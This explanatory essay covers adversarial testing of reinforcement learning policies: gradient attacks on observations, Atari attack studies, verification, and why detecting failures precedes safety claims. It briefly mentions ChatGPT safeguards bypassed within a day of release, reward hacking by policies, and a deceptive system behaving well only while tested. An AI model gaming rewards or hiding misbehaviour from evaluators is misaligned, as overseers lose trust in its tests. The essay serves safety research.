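# Testing reinforcement learning policies against adversaries, and why knowing a system is unsafe comes before making it safe

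## How a trained policy works and how it can be attacked

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task by trial and error. The program acts and receives a numerical reward, and a training algorithm adjusts it to collect more reward in future. Researchers have used this method to build programs that play Go and Atari games, control walking robots, and drive vehicles. Training produces a policy, which is the rule, usually a neural network, that picks an action based on what the program observes. Adversarial testing is the search for inputs, disturbances or opponents that make a policy fail. It is useful because a policy can do well over thousands of ordinary runs and still fail badly when someone deliberately chooses the conditions it faces.

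### States, actions and returns

A policy might control a simulated two-legged robot that has to stay upright. The *state* is everything required to compute the simulation's next instant: the angle and speed of every joint, the friction of the floor, and the wind. The *observation* is the part of the state that the policy receives, perhaps a dozen sensor readings. The *action* is a set of motor commands. After each action, the simulator moves to a new state and gives a *reward*, such as one point for each step on which the torso stays above a certain height. An *episode* is one run from a starting condition until, in this case, the robot falls or reaches the thousandth step. The *return* is the total reward from that run, which is about 40 if the robot falls on step 40 and 1,000 if it stands throughout.

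The standard formal model is the Markov decision process, which has five parts:

M = (S, A, P, R, γ)

S is the set of states and A is the set of actions. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes rewards count for less the later they arrive. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action. When the observation doesn't capture the full state, as with the robot, the model also needs a set of observations and their probabilities, and is called a *partially observable* Markov decision process. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attacks and defences, reports that most work in the field uses this more general version.

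The *value function* V(s) is the average return a policy collects from state s onwards. For a good balancing policy, this value is high when the robot stands straight and low when it leans at 40 degrees. The *action-value function* Q(s, a) is the average return from state s if the policy takes action a first.

At the start of training, the network's weights are random and the robot falls immediately. The algorithm runs many episodes, compares the returns that followed different actions, and changes the weights to make actions with better consequences more likely. Trust region policy optimization (TRPO) and asynchronous advantage actor-critic (A3C) adjust the action probabilities directly. A deep Q-network (DQN) instead learns to estimate Q(s, a), and its policy takes the action with the highest estimate. Nobody supplies the correct action during training, so an attacker has no ready definition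 of a wrong action.

In self-play, a policy learns a game by playing against copies or earlier versions of itself. AlphaZero, a successor to Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, reached superhuman strength in Go, chess and shogi this way, without learning from records of human games.

### Adversarial examples in image classifiers

Testers borrowed their first attacks from work on image classifiers, networks that sort pictures into classes such as "dog" or "truck". In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) used a numerical optimiser to search for the smallest change to a picture that would make a network assign it to a chosen wrong class. For every network they studied and every picture they tried, they found a hardly visible change that worked. They called the altered pictures adversarial examples. Testing with random noise alone would have missed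 this weakness almost entirely. On handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1, noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but the classifier still got 51% of them right. Optimised changes with a standard deviation near 0.06 reduced its accuracy to 0%.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed an explanation for adversarial examples that also gives a fast way to create them. Suppose a classifier computes a score by multiplying each of n input numbers by a weight and adding up the results. An attacker who shifts every input by a tiny amount ε, in the direction given by the sign of its weight, changes the score by εmn, where m is the average magnitude of the weights. The change in the score therefore grows with the number of inputs, even though no single input changes by more than ε. Deep networks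 are not linear, but Goodfellow and his co-authors argued that they are close enough to linear for the same attack to work. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this assumption and found that networks were less linear along the attack's direction than along a random one. This casts doubt on the explanation, though the attack still works.

The weakness has also persisted through a decade of attempts to remove it. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, describe a standard network that correctly classifies 94.78% of the small photographs in the CIFAR-10 test set, but 0% once an attacker may shift each colour value by up to 8/255 of its range. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 98 networks whose developers had hardened them against attacks of this size, and the most robust classified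 only 75.28% correctly under attack. That figure is an upper bound, as Salvatore and colleagues point out, because a stronger attack may exist that nobody has tried.

### Two gradient attacks and a worked example

A network's *loss*, J, is a number that grows as the output moves away from the right answer. Training computes the gradient of J with respect to the weights and uses it to adjust them so that J falls. An attacker changes the input instead, using the gradient of J with respect to the input to make J rise. The *fast gradient sign method* (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues does this in a single step. It uses only the sign of each gradient component, so every input number changes by the same amount, ε.

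With a policy there is no right answer to move away from. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, got round this by treating the action that the policy already prefers, â, as the right one. *Gimitest* (2026), which describes a tool for testing policies, spells out the assumption behind this step: that the victim, the policy under attack, is optimal. With o for the true observation, õ for the altered one and θ for the weights, the attack is

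õ = o + ε · sign(∇ₒ J(θ, o, â))

Suppose the robot chooses between a step forward and a step back, on the basis of four readings: forward lean, speed of the lean, forward drift of the hips, and bend of the knees. Its policy is linear. It computes

g = 2 × lean + speed + drift − bend

and steps forward if g is positive, back if g is negative. With readings of 0.10, 0.05, −0.03 and 0.05, g is 0.17 and the robot steps forward, as it should. Now allow an attacker ε = 0.04. The loss rises as g falls, so FGSM lowers the first three readings by 0.04 and raises the fourth, which gives 0.06, 0.01, −0.07 and 0.09. The new g is 0.12 + 0.01 − 0.07 − 0.09 = −0.03, and the robot steps back. The magnitudes of the weights add up to 5, so the attacker can move g by 5 × 0.04 = 0.20, just enough to overcome 0.17. There are sixteen ways to move each of the four readings up or down by 0.04, and this is the only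 one that changes the action.

Random changes are far less likely to work on a game screen. A common input for Atari policies is a stack of four grey images of 84 × 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers. In a linear policy whose weights all have magnitude m, shifting each number by 0.001 moves the score by about 28m if every shift has the right sign, and typically by about 0.17m if the signs are random.

Real policies are curved, and a gradient computed at o may mislead a little distance away. *Projected gradient descent* (PGD) therefore takes several smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each:

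oₖ₊₁ = Π( oₖ + α · sign(∇ₒ J(θ, oₖ, â)) )

The projection Π moves any number that is more than ε from its original value back to the nearest permitted one. On the linear robot policy, PGD ends at the same point as FGSM because the gradient's signs never change. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better.

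Against policies, unlike classifiers, the iterated attack, PGD, is not reliably stronger than FGSM. In *RoAd-RL*, Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026) ran both attacks on agents trained in LunarLander, a simulated landing task where each observation is eight numbers. They measured, in effect, the average return over perturbation sizes up to 0.05 as a share of the return without attack. A DQN agent fell to 0.793 under FGSM but only to 0.848 under PGD. An agent trained with soft actor-critic, an algorithm for continuous controls, fell to 0.967 under FGSM and 0.590 under PGD. Neither attack had much effect on agents in a highway-driving simulation.

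Part of the reason may be that both methods maximise the loss at a single moment, which is only a proxy for reducing the return. Doing so can even raise the return. A third LunarLander agent, which already played poorly, scored higher under FGSM than without it, at 1.282. Mohan and colleagues attribute this to the perturbation acting as helpful noise and warn against reading it as robustness. The assumption that an agent's preferred action is the right one plainly fails for an agent like this.

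### Measuring the size of a perturbation

The limit ε applies to the size of a change, which is measured with a norm. The robot example uses the ℓ∞ norm, the largest change to any single number. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line length of the whole change, and the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the sizes of the individual changes. Huang and colleagues tried all three, and made them comparable by setting each limit to the size, in that norm, of a perturbation that changes every input by ε. With 28,224 inputs and ε = 0.001, the ℓ1 limit is about 28, enough to turn 28 inputs from black to white and leave the rest unchanged. In Pong, the ℓ1 attack added a false ball below the real one, and the policy missed the real ball and lost the point.

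The ℓ∞ attack is invisible at this size because a change of 0.001 is about a quarter of one grey level in an ordinary 8-bit image, so it disappears when the picture goes back into that format. Someone who could only alter the screen therefore could not deliver it. The change has to be made to the numbers after the image is converted from 8-bit. Whether any real attacker could do that is a matter for the threat model, which specifies what the attacker can change, how much, and what it knows about the victim.

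### Attackers with and without the weights

Both formulas use a gradient, and computing it requires the network's weights. An attacker who has the weights works in a *white-box* setting, and one who lacks them works in a *black-box* setting. Keeping the weights secret gives limited protection, because adversarial examples transfer from one network to another. Szegedy and colleagues altered images of digits to fool one classifier, and a second classifier with smaller layers got 20.3% of them wrong. Larger random noise caused the second classifier no errors. A black-box attacker can therefore train a substitute network on the same task, use its gradients to make adversarial examples, and use those on the real target. Mądry and colleagues treat such transfer attacks as weaker than white-box attacks, and their hardened networks resisted them better.

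Some attacks don't need the substitute's gradients either. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes attackers trained with reinforcement learning, in which a second network receives the observation and outputs a perturbation. The attacker in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) has even less information. It learns from recordings of safe behaviour, which need not come from the victim, and makes no trial queries.

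### The demonstrations of 2017

Three papers in the first half of 2017 showed that policies share the weakness of classifiers. In the broadest, Huang and colleagues tested three algorithms (DQN, TRPO and A3C) on four Atari games (Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders). For each pairing of algorithm and game, they trained five policies, attacked up to three of the best with FGSM, and averaged the score over ten episodes. DQN's policy jumps from one action to another without intermediate probabilities, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. They had to convert DQN's estimates into smooth probabilities to compute the attack.

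Every pairing of game and algorithm was vulnerable. With ε = 0.001 under the ℓ∞ norm, the score fell by half or more "in many cases"; the paper plots the individual losses but does not tabulate them. DQN policies were the most vulnerable, especially in Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. Perturbations computed on a different policy trained with the same algorithm reduced scores less than white-box perturbations did. Those computed on a policy trained with another algorithm had a still smaller effect, though they still cut the score significantly in most games.

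Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, compared FGSM perturbations with random noise on an A3C agent playing Pong from 42 × 42 images. Uniform random noise of up to 0.02 per pixel barely affected the agent, while noise of up to 0.05 degraded its performance severely. FGSM damaged performance with perturbations of 0.001 and 0.005, a fiftieth and a tenth of the larger noise level.

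In the earliest of the three studies, *Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks*, Behzadan and Munir (2017) attacked a policy that was still learning, while the other two studies held the victim fixed. They trained a DQN on their own version of Pong. The attacker had a policy for losing the game and a replica of the victim's network, which it trained on the same observations. At each step it altered the next frames so that the replica would favour the losing move, then passed them to the victim. It made these perturbations with a method that changes only the most influential pixels, which had succeeded on all 100 sampled observations at every checkpoint. More than 70% of the perturbations also worked on a second, separately trained network. The victim's score dropped below that of an undisturbed learner and stayed there. The paper provides little evidence about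 magnitude, since it gives neither a value for the perturbation limit nor a figure for the lost score.

### How errors build up over an episode

A classifier that mislabels one photograph meets the next photograph unchanged. For a policy the next input depends on the last action, as the steps of an attacked episode make plain:

õₜ = oₜ + δₜ,  aₜ = π(õₜ),  sₜ₊₁ ~ P( · | sₜ, aₜ)

The attacker adds a perturbation δₜ to the observation, the policy π acts on the altered observation, and the environment draws its next state from the true current state and the action. In this setting, formalised in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020), the attacker never changes the true state directly, so the harm comes through the victim's own action. *ARB4WM* (2026), a robustness benchmark for continuous control, therefore includes future states and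 accumulated returns, as well as the immediate action, in what a perturbation can change.

When the robot steps back at a forward lean of 0.10, the lean grows. Every later observation differs from what it would have been, even if the attacker does nothing more, and the robot may drift into postures that training seldom covered. But errors do not always accumulate. If the lean doubles to 0.20 and the other readings stay the same, g rises to 0.37, and an attacker who can shift it by only 0.20 can't change the action. The policy steps forward again, and the mistake does no lasting harm unless the lean has already passed the point of recovery, in which case one altered observation has ended the episode.

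Kos and Song attacked a Pong agent with FGSM perturbations. Perturbing every tenth frame, about 125 times an episode, did little damage, because the agent had nine clean frames in which to correct itself. When each perturbation stayed in place until the next one replaced it, the attack worked as well as computing a new one for every frame. They then perturbed frames only when the agent's value function was above a threshold, which meant that the agent was close to scoring. This took about 120 perturbations an episode and did far more damage than perturbing every tenth frame. It was a first step towards attacks planned over a whole episode.

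## Why a failure has to be detectable before it can be repaired

The ordinary scores of the Atari policies in the 2017 studies did not show that a change of a thousandth in each input could halve them. Researchers had to run the attack to find out. Results like this motivate the claim that people must be able to detect a system's failures before they can justifiably call it safe. The claim is easy to overstate, and some versions of it are false.

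### The steps of the argument

Suppose a developer has two balancing policies for the two-legged robot, and both stay upright for all thousand steps in every test. One of them would fall on a slippery floor with the wind from the left, a combination that none of the tests included. The developer has the same evidence about both policies, and so has no reason to redesign or hold back the faulty one rather than the other.

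Developers can still guard against failures they haven't found. They can fit a harness that catches the robot however it falls, or keep people out of its reach. These precautions reduce the harm from a fall but leave the weakness in the policy, and someone still has to check that the harness will hold the robot's weight.

To remove the weakness by training, the developer needs either examples of the failure or a measure of it. Training adjusts the weights θ to raise the average return over the episodes it collects. If a fraction p of those episodes combine the slippery floor with the left wind, then

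average return = (1 − p) · A(θ) + p · B(θ)

where A is the average return in ordinary episodes and B the average return under the rare combination. When p is zero, B drops out. Two sets of weights that do equally well in ordinary episodes then count as equally good, even if one of them falls every time the rare combination comes up. The policy may cope anyway, because something it learned elsewhere carries over, but the developer has no grounds for counting on that.

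A training algorithm can use a measure of robustness instead of examples of failures. The magnitudes of the linear robot policy's weights add up to 5, so an attacker must be able to shift each reading by at least 0.17 / 5 = 0.034 to bring the score g down from 0.17 to zero. The algorithm could increase this minimum shift without using any attacked observations, but only if somebody had thought of this kind of failure and chosen a measure that captures it.

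After a repair, the developer has to run the attack again, because a badly chosen measure, such as the total size of the weights, can improve while the policy remains unsafe. Suppose the developer knows that large weights help the attacker and halves all of them. Their magnitudes now add up to 2.5, and an attacker with ε = 0.04 can move g by 0.10 instead of 0.20. But g has also halved, to 0.085, so the same attack still takes it to −0.015 and the robot still steps back.

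How much a passed test is worth depends on its chance of exposing a repair that hadn't worked. Call that chance d, and suppose that a sound repair always passes. If the developer gave the repair a probability q of having worked before the test, then after a pass

P(repair worked | pass) = q / (q + (1 − q)(1 − d))

With q = 0.5 and d = 0.9, a pass raises the probability to 0.91. With d = 0.01 it raises it to 0.503. If d is zero, the probability stays at 0.5 however often the developer repeats the test.

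A developer can also pass a good test with a repair that is too narrow. If training includes only the one attacked observation the tester found, the policy may learn the right action there and keep the wrong one a short distance away. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research non-profit FAR.AI, describes a similar problem in image classifiers trained on attacks with small perturbations. The usual attacks failed because the networks had become robust in a tiny region around each input, but adversarial examples made on a different network still fooled them. Only this second attack revealed that the repair was too narrow, so testers need to search a repaired system for new failures as well as rerun the old attack.

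### Three readings of the claim

Developers can do safety work before there is a failure to repair, such as limiting the force of the motors or choosing a design that is easier to analyse. The steps above concern only the repair of a particular failure, so they don't support reading "detection comes before safety" as a rule that developers must find failures before any safety work starts. That rule would also imply that a developer who got everything right the first time had done no safety work.

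It can also be read as a rule about evidence, that nobody should claim a system is safe until it has been through a test that could have shown it wasn't. The steps do support this reading. Somebody must have looked for a failure in a way that would probably have found one, even if none turned up. An attempted proof counts as a test if it could have failed.

Finding a failure doesn't make a system safer by itself. It lets people repair the policy or decide not to deploy it, and the harm goes down when they do one of these. If a tester reports that the robot falls on wet floors and nobody acts on the report, the robot will keep falling.

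A system can be safe even if nobody can show that it is, and this is an objection to all three readings. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) reports that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and credits better engineering theory with bringing the rate below 0.4% per decade. The other three quarters stood, whether or not anyone could have shown in advance that they would, but a traveller in 1875 had little way of telling which bridges were safe to cross. The evidence reading still holds because it concerns what people are entitled to claim, and it allows for systems that are safe by luck.

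Insisting on evidence means that developers will hold back some systems that would have done no harm. Whether that is acceptable depends on how bad a failure would be. Dalrymple and colleagues would put the burden of proof on developers only above some threshold of risk or capability.

### What a test buys the developer

In a 2020 podcast interview with Daniel Filan, Adam Gleave, then a graduate student at Berkeley, discussed his work on opponents trained to beat one fixed policy. He argued that developers can use such tests on the product of any training method, and that this makes the overall process more reliable because they won't deploy systems that look unsafe. But tests rule out only certain bad systems. If a training method inherently produces bad ones, testing only delays the need for a better method.

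Suppose 30% of trained policies have a serious flaw, and a test catches 80% of the flawed policies and passes every sound one. Testing then lowers the share of deployed policies that are flawed from 30% to about 8% (0.06 / 0.76). If the training method instead gives every policy the flaw, the test still rejects 80% of them, but every policy that passes is flawed. A developer who retrains after each rejection will, on average, reject four policies before deploying a flawed one.

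This assumes that each new attempt has the same chance of passing the test while still being unsafe, but FAR.AI expects that chance to grow. After an expensive training run, a laboratory will be reluctant to discard the result over one failed check, and will probably adjust the training and try again. The test result then influences the training, and the laboratory may end up with a system that passes the test without being any safer. Benchmarks have the same problem, since researchers who keep checking their work against the same test set end up tuning to it. FAR.AI therefore recommends keeping testing tools separate from training and using several unrelated kinds of test.

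Gleave's results give a reason not to rely on tests that engineers think up by hand. An OpenAI team had trained the policies he attacked, and he thought their evaluation was good by the standards of the field. They had even tested one policy by applying random forces, and it coped well. But an opponent trained to make such policies fail could still do so in ways nobody had imagined. Gleave concluded that developers need automated searches similar to fuzz testing, in which software engineers feed a program large numbers of generated inputs to see what breaks.

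### Passing a test and being free of bugs

Software engineers had a version of this debate half a century earlier. In *Concern for Correctness as a Guiding Principle for Program Composition*, Dijkstra (1970) argued that testing can efficiently show that a program has bugs but can never show that it has none. His favourite illustration, from the lecture *On the reliability of programs*, was the multiplication circuit of his university's computer. It multiplied pairs of 27-bit numbers, so there were 2⁵⁴ possible multiplications. At 2¹⁴ a second, trying each one once would take 2⁴⁰ seconds, or about 30,000 years. Any sample that a tester could run in practice would cover a negligible fraction of the cases and could miss whole classes of critical ones.

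*Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that Dijkstra knew his dictum had exceptions. He accepted that a tester can prove a function correct by trying every input, if there are few enough inputs. That might be possible for a policy that plays a small board game, but it isn't for an Atari policy, because the number of possible screen inputs has about 68,000 digits. Most of those inputs would never appear in a game, but nobody has a list of the ones that would.

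Dijkstra also complained that programmers didn't take failed tests seriously enough. Mathematicians accept that one counterexample disproves a conjecture, he wrote, yet a programmer whose program fails will protest that it was only a very special case. With policies, that protest is sometimes reasonable. If a tester deliberately looks for a way to make a robot fall and finds one, this disproves the claim that the robot never falls, but the robot may still fall less than once in 10,000 ordinary episodes, because the search doesn't measure how often falls happen.

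If passing a test can't show that a system has no bugs, a pass may do harm by making people think it has none. Dalrymple and colleagues note that OpenAI had ChatGPT evaluated in detail over several months, yet users got around its precautions within a day of its release. They also give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a safety driver having to step in. That record is evidence of safety only while traffic stays as it was during the trial, and other drivers may become more aggressive around such cars once they are used to them.

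In these cases, people conclude too much from the test. By the formula above, a pass on a test with a small d should hardly change anyone's mind. One remedy is to include the test's limits in the safety claim. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), which reviews the safety of systems that plan with a learned model of their surroundings, recommends stating the domain, the threat condition, the time horizon and the version tested. For the robot, a claim might read: "Version 3 of this policy stayed upright for 1,000 steps on dry floors, in every run, with sensor errors of up to 0.04." Such a claim won't mislead anyone who reads all of it, but the person deciding on deployment may still be falsely assured if they are told only that the policy is "safe".

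### Testing combined with training and proof

Dijkstra's remedy was to look inside programs rather than test them better. He argued that testing is all people can do as long as they treat a program as a black box. He wanted programmers to choose structures simple enough to reason about and to write the proof of correctness together with the program. He thought this might eventually reduce the number of test cases to zero.

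Nobody writes the weights of a neural network line by line, so his method doesn't carry over directly. In the interview *Pushmeet Kohli on DeepMind’s plan to make AI systems robust & reliable* (Wiblin and Harris, 2019), Kohli, who led DeepMind's safe and robust AI team, described his team's substitute, which combined stress testing, training to a specification, and formal verification.

The stress tests are adaptive, meaning that the tester chooses each test based on how the system handled the last one. For example, a tester can watch how a self-driving car handles one route and use what they learn to choose a harder one, even if the car made no mistakes.

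Training to a specification is based on Kohli's view of machine learning as a translation service that turns a description of the desired behaviour into a system. This description is usually a list of examples, which is always incomplete, so his team also trained systems to have more general properties, such as giving the same output when the input changes slightly.

Verification can cover an infinite set of inputs in a single calculation. For the robot, every observation within 0.04 of the true readings gives a g within 0.20 of 0.17, which is between −0.03 and 0.37. This range includes negative values, so the attempt to prove that the robot always steps forward fails. Because the attempt can fail, it is a test in the sense that the evidence reading requires.

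Kohli was hopeful about the mathematics. He noted that although no method can decide for every program whether it will eventually stop, engineers now have good tools that can decide this for many particular programs. He also thought neural networks were in one respect easier to analyse than ordinary software, because they consist of simple, uniform parts. In his view, the harder problem was specifying what a system should do, because people can't verify that it meets a requirement they can't specify.

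In an interview that Bensinger excerpted as *Kohli episode discussion in 80K's Christiano interview* (2019), AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano was enthusiastic about all the techniques he knew from Kohli's team. He said that ordinary training uses only cases a developer has already generated or met, so it does nothing to rule out a catastrophic failure in a new situation. Adversarial testing and training add some of the missing information, he said, but the adversary won't think of everything. He saw verification as partly a response to that basic limitation.

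Christiano guessed, though, that he was less optimistic than Kohli, and put the chance that humanity mishandles AI and loses most of the value of its future at tens of percent. This was partly because he expected companies to look for some failures and not others. They will find and fix products that misunderstand their users anyway, because those products don't sell. He worried more about a capable system that understands what people want but isn't trying to bring it about. A test for misunderstanding would not detect this problem, because the system would pass.

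### Worst cases when nobody is attacking

Most robots are unlikely to be attacked, but testing a warehouse robot against an adversary can reveal faults that would eventually appear in ordinary use. Kohli argued that developers can't rely on a known defect staying hidden, because either nature or an adversary will expose it. A fault that appears in one episode in 100,000 will probably not show up in a thousand ordinary test runs, but it will appear about once a day in a fleet that runs 100,000 episodes a day. Kohli compared safety work to a seat belt, which makes little difference on a one-kilometre drive but a great deal of difference on a drive around the world. Gleave also argued that his results matter beyond security, since a policy can run into the same situations by chance.

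This reasoning applies more to some failures than to others. The attack on Atari screens uses a finely tuned pattern that chance will not produce, so a policy's failure under it is weak evidence about ordinary use. A fall caused by a slippery floor and a side wind is stronger evidence, because both conditions occur in ordinary use. A tester concerned with accidents should search among conditions that could occur together.

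Training can also exploit flaws in a reward, as an attacker would. For many tasks nobody can write the reward as a formula, so developers train a second network, called a reward model, on people's judgements of good and bad behaviour. They then train the policy to get high scores from the reward model. If the reward model overrates some useless behaviour, the training algorithm has many chances to find and reinforce it.

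Suppose the reward model misjudges one behaviour in a thousand and scores each of those above any good one. A reviewer who checks ten behaviours at random has about a 1% chance of finding a misjudged one. A search that tries 5,000 behaviours at random and keeps the highest scorer ends on a misjudged one with probability 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or 99.3%. Being right 99.9% of the time is therefore almost no protection against such a search. Real training also selects for high scores, though it doesn't sample behaviours independently.

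FAR.AI gives two cases from practice. In the first, reward models for language models give high scores to some gibberish, so developers have to penalise the policy for drifting too far from the model it started as. In the second, people judged the behaviour, and training produced a policy that appeared to have grasped an object when it hadn't.

FAR.AI, in a ranking it calls subjective, rates the risk of such exploitation as high when a policy trains on the output of a learned reward model or overseer. It rates the risk as low to medium when developers use a tool only to inspect the finished system, because the policy then gets no reward for fooling the tool. People can correct the reward model during training if they notice the problem before the policy has learned to exploit it. To detect such problems, FAR.AI suggests resetting the policy to an earlier stage, retraining it with the current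 reward model, and comparing the result with the policy that learned from the older one. If the two behave differently, the older reward model may have had a weakness that the policy was exploiting.

### Systems designed to be safe from the start

Dalrymple and colleagues would rather not depend on finding failures. They accept that red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour, finds concrete failures that developers can fix, but they deny that it can give a quantified guarantee. Every such assessment assumes that the test conditions are close enough to those in real use, and a deceptive system might detect that it is being tested and behave well until the test ends.

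Their alternative, guaranteed safe AI, has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or bounds the probability of harm under that model. For the robot, the world model would cover joints, floor and wind. The specification might require the chance of a fall in any hour to be below one in a million, and the verifier would have to show that the policy stays within that limit.

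If verification works, a developer could have good grounds for calling a system safe even if no one has ever seen it fail. That would refute the rule that failures must be found before safety work starts, but not the reading about evidence, because the verifier is itself a check that an unsafe system should fail.

The guarantee also holds only as far as the world model is right. If the model assumes that floor friction never drops below 0.4, the verifier may correctly prove that the robot stays up, but the robot may still fall on wet tiles with a friction of 0.3. Dalrymple and colleagues ask for a world model that covers every relevant effect and makes cautious assumptions where feasible. Checking whether a given model does this requires measuring real floors. Donald Knuth, another computer scientist, joked about the gap between proof and practice in 1977, when he warned readers to beware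 of bugs in a piece of code because he had "only proved it correct, not tried it" (quoted in University of Washington, 2014).

*Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) examined 135 game models that language models had written as code. All but one passed a mechanical audit, but only 28 exactly matched the reference description of the game. A typical error was to add structure that the game didn't have, such as an extra level of bidding. An error like this changes the safety calculation, and correct planning afterwards can't fix it. The games were small and discrete, and engineers who build a model of a robot by hand may do much better, but a check on a model's form can still miss errors in its content.

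Specifications can be wrong as well. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), which covers AI agents that act in the physical world, warns that it is easy to make mistakes when writing one, though less so for small, stable requirements such as speed limits and workspace bounds. Some recent proposals for safety by construction therefore include detection. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes an agent that, as it learns, improves its world model and detects, measures and corrects departures from the specification.

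Proof is still an option. *Dijkstra's Aircraft* (Brucker, 2016) notes that engineers have verified complete operating system kernels. Dijkstra argued that requirements can be exact without being complete, so a programmer can prove the few broad properties that are already clear. For the robot, someone would first have to define a fall and list the floors, winds and sensor errors the claim covers. A tester attacking the policy needs the same information.

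## Deciding what counts as failure and what the attacker may do

Two testers can attack the same walking policy and reach opposite conclusions because one counts falls while the other averages returns, or because one lets the attacker introduce larger sensor errors. A tester should make these choices and write them down before running any tests. Someone who picks the measure after seeing the results can usually find one that supports the conclusion they wanted.

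### Counting falls or averaging returns

The simplest outcome to measure is the drop in average return. It works for any task that has a reward, but it can hide the failures that matter. Suppose a tester compares two policies for the balancing robot, which can earn up to 1,000 points by staying up. Policy A falls in 10% of episodes, always on step 900, and averages 0.9 × 1,000 + 0.1 × 900 = 990. Policy B falls in 2% of episodes, always on step 40, and averages 0.98 × 1,000 + 0.02 × 40 = 980.8. A has the higher average return, although it falls five times as often. If a fall could injure somebody nearby, the tester should count falls.

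An attack can raise a policy's return while making the policy more dangerous. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022) showed this in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, which studied policies trained to maximise return while keeping a separate cost, such as a penalty for collisions, below a limit. A car might arrive sooner by passing closer to other cars, so some policies earn more than the best policy that respects the limit. Liu and colleagues call these policies "tempting", and all of them break the limit, because no policy that respects it can earn more than the best one that does. An attacker who raises that best policy's return by altering its observations therefore also makes it break the limit. A tester who looked only at returns would record an improvement. Attacks designed to lower the return did not always cause violations.

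A failure event needs an exact definition. "Fall" might mean that the robot's torso drops below 0.6 metres at any step. This definition would count going down on one knee and getting up again as a fall. A tester who doesn't consider that a failure could require the torso to stay below that height for 50 steps.

### What the attacker can change

An attacker can interfere at several points between the policy and its surroundings. Gu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Gymnasium*, built a collection of more than sixty test tasks around three of them, which fit into one line:

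õₜ = F(oₜ),  aₜ = π(õₜ),  ãₜ = G(aₜ),  sₜ₊₁ ~ P′( · | sₜ, ãₜ)

F alters the observation, G alters the action before it reaches the motors, and P′ replaces the normal physics P. On the robot, F might turn a lean of 0.10 into 0.06, G might deliver only 80% of the commanded force, and P′ might describe a slippery floor. In one example, Gu and colleagues lengthen a simulated robot's torso from 0.3 to 0.5. The attacker can also be another agent, which affects the victim only through its own permitted moves. Gu and colleagues include a task in which a second robot arm gets in the way of the first. Wu and colleagues also list rewards as a target, but tampering with training data or rewards is a different problem because it damages the policy before the tester receives it.

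The meaning of a failure depends on what the attacker can change. False observations do harm only through the victim's own decisions, but a strong enough wind will knock the robot over whatever it decides. A tester who attacks the motors or the physics should check that some policy can survive the conditions, for instance by training one in that wind. If that policy also falls every time, the tester learns little about the victim.

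### Limits on size, number and speed of change

The usual limit, ε, applies to each step separately. With ε = 0.04, an attacker could shift one reading by a total of 40 over 1,000 steps. If the tester caps the total at 2 for the whole episode, the attacker can make only 50 shifts of 0.04 and has to save them for moments when the robot is least able to recover. A tester can also limit the number of perturbed steps, which favours timed attacks like Kos and Song's on Pong. Per-step limits suit sensor errors that are always present, while per-episode limits suit an attacker who takes a risk with every change.

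A limit per step still lets the attacker push the lean reading up by 0.04 on one step and down by 0.04 on the next. Real disturbances seldom behave like that. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*, give the example of a wind that blows hard to the southeast at one moment and to the northwest at the next. Preparing a policy for such an attacker, they argue, may make it too cautious. They therefore studied "temporally coupled" attacks, which have a second limit, on how fast the perturbation δ can change:

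‖δₜ‖ ≤ ε  and  ‖δₜ₊₁ − δₜ‖ ≤ ε̄

They mostly set ε̄ to a fifth of ε. For the robot that would be 0.008, so the attacker would need ten steps to move the error in a reading from −0.04 to +0.04. If ε̄ is 2ε or more, the second limit has no effect.

Liang and colleagues tested observation attacks on five simulated robots and trained a new attacker against each agent. Some agents trained to resist ordinary attacks did worse against the coupled ones, even though the second limit only takes options away from the attacker. One of these agents, trained with a method called WocaR, tended to fall to one side, and it did better when Liang and colleagues loosened the second limit. An attacker without that limit could have used the same steady push, so its weaker result means it hadn't found the best attack available to it. The smaller set of options made a good attack easier to find. A tester who runs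 only the uncoupled attack can therefore overrate a policy, even if the threat model allows both.

Liang and colleagues also proposed a training method, GRAD, in which the agent and the attacker take turns training against a growing collection of each other's earlier versions. Under coupled attacks on observations, GRAD agents earned on average 45% more reward than the strongest alternative. Longer training may explain part of this lead, since GRAD agents trained for 10 to 20 million steps and one family of alternatives for 2 to 10 million. Robustness to perturbations also did not protect the agents from every change in physics. When Liang and colleagues changed the range of a motor in the back of HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the GRAD agent's return dropped from 6,047 to 1,369, though two agents trained for uncertain physics scored lower, at 1,143 and 768.

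### Attacks that the victim can't notice

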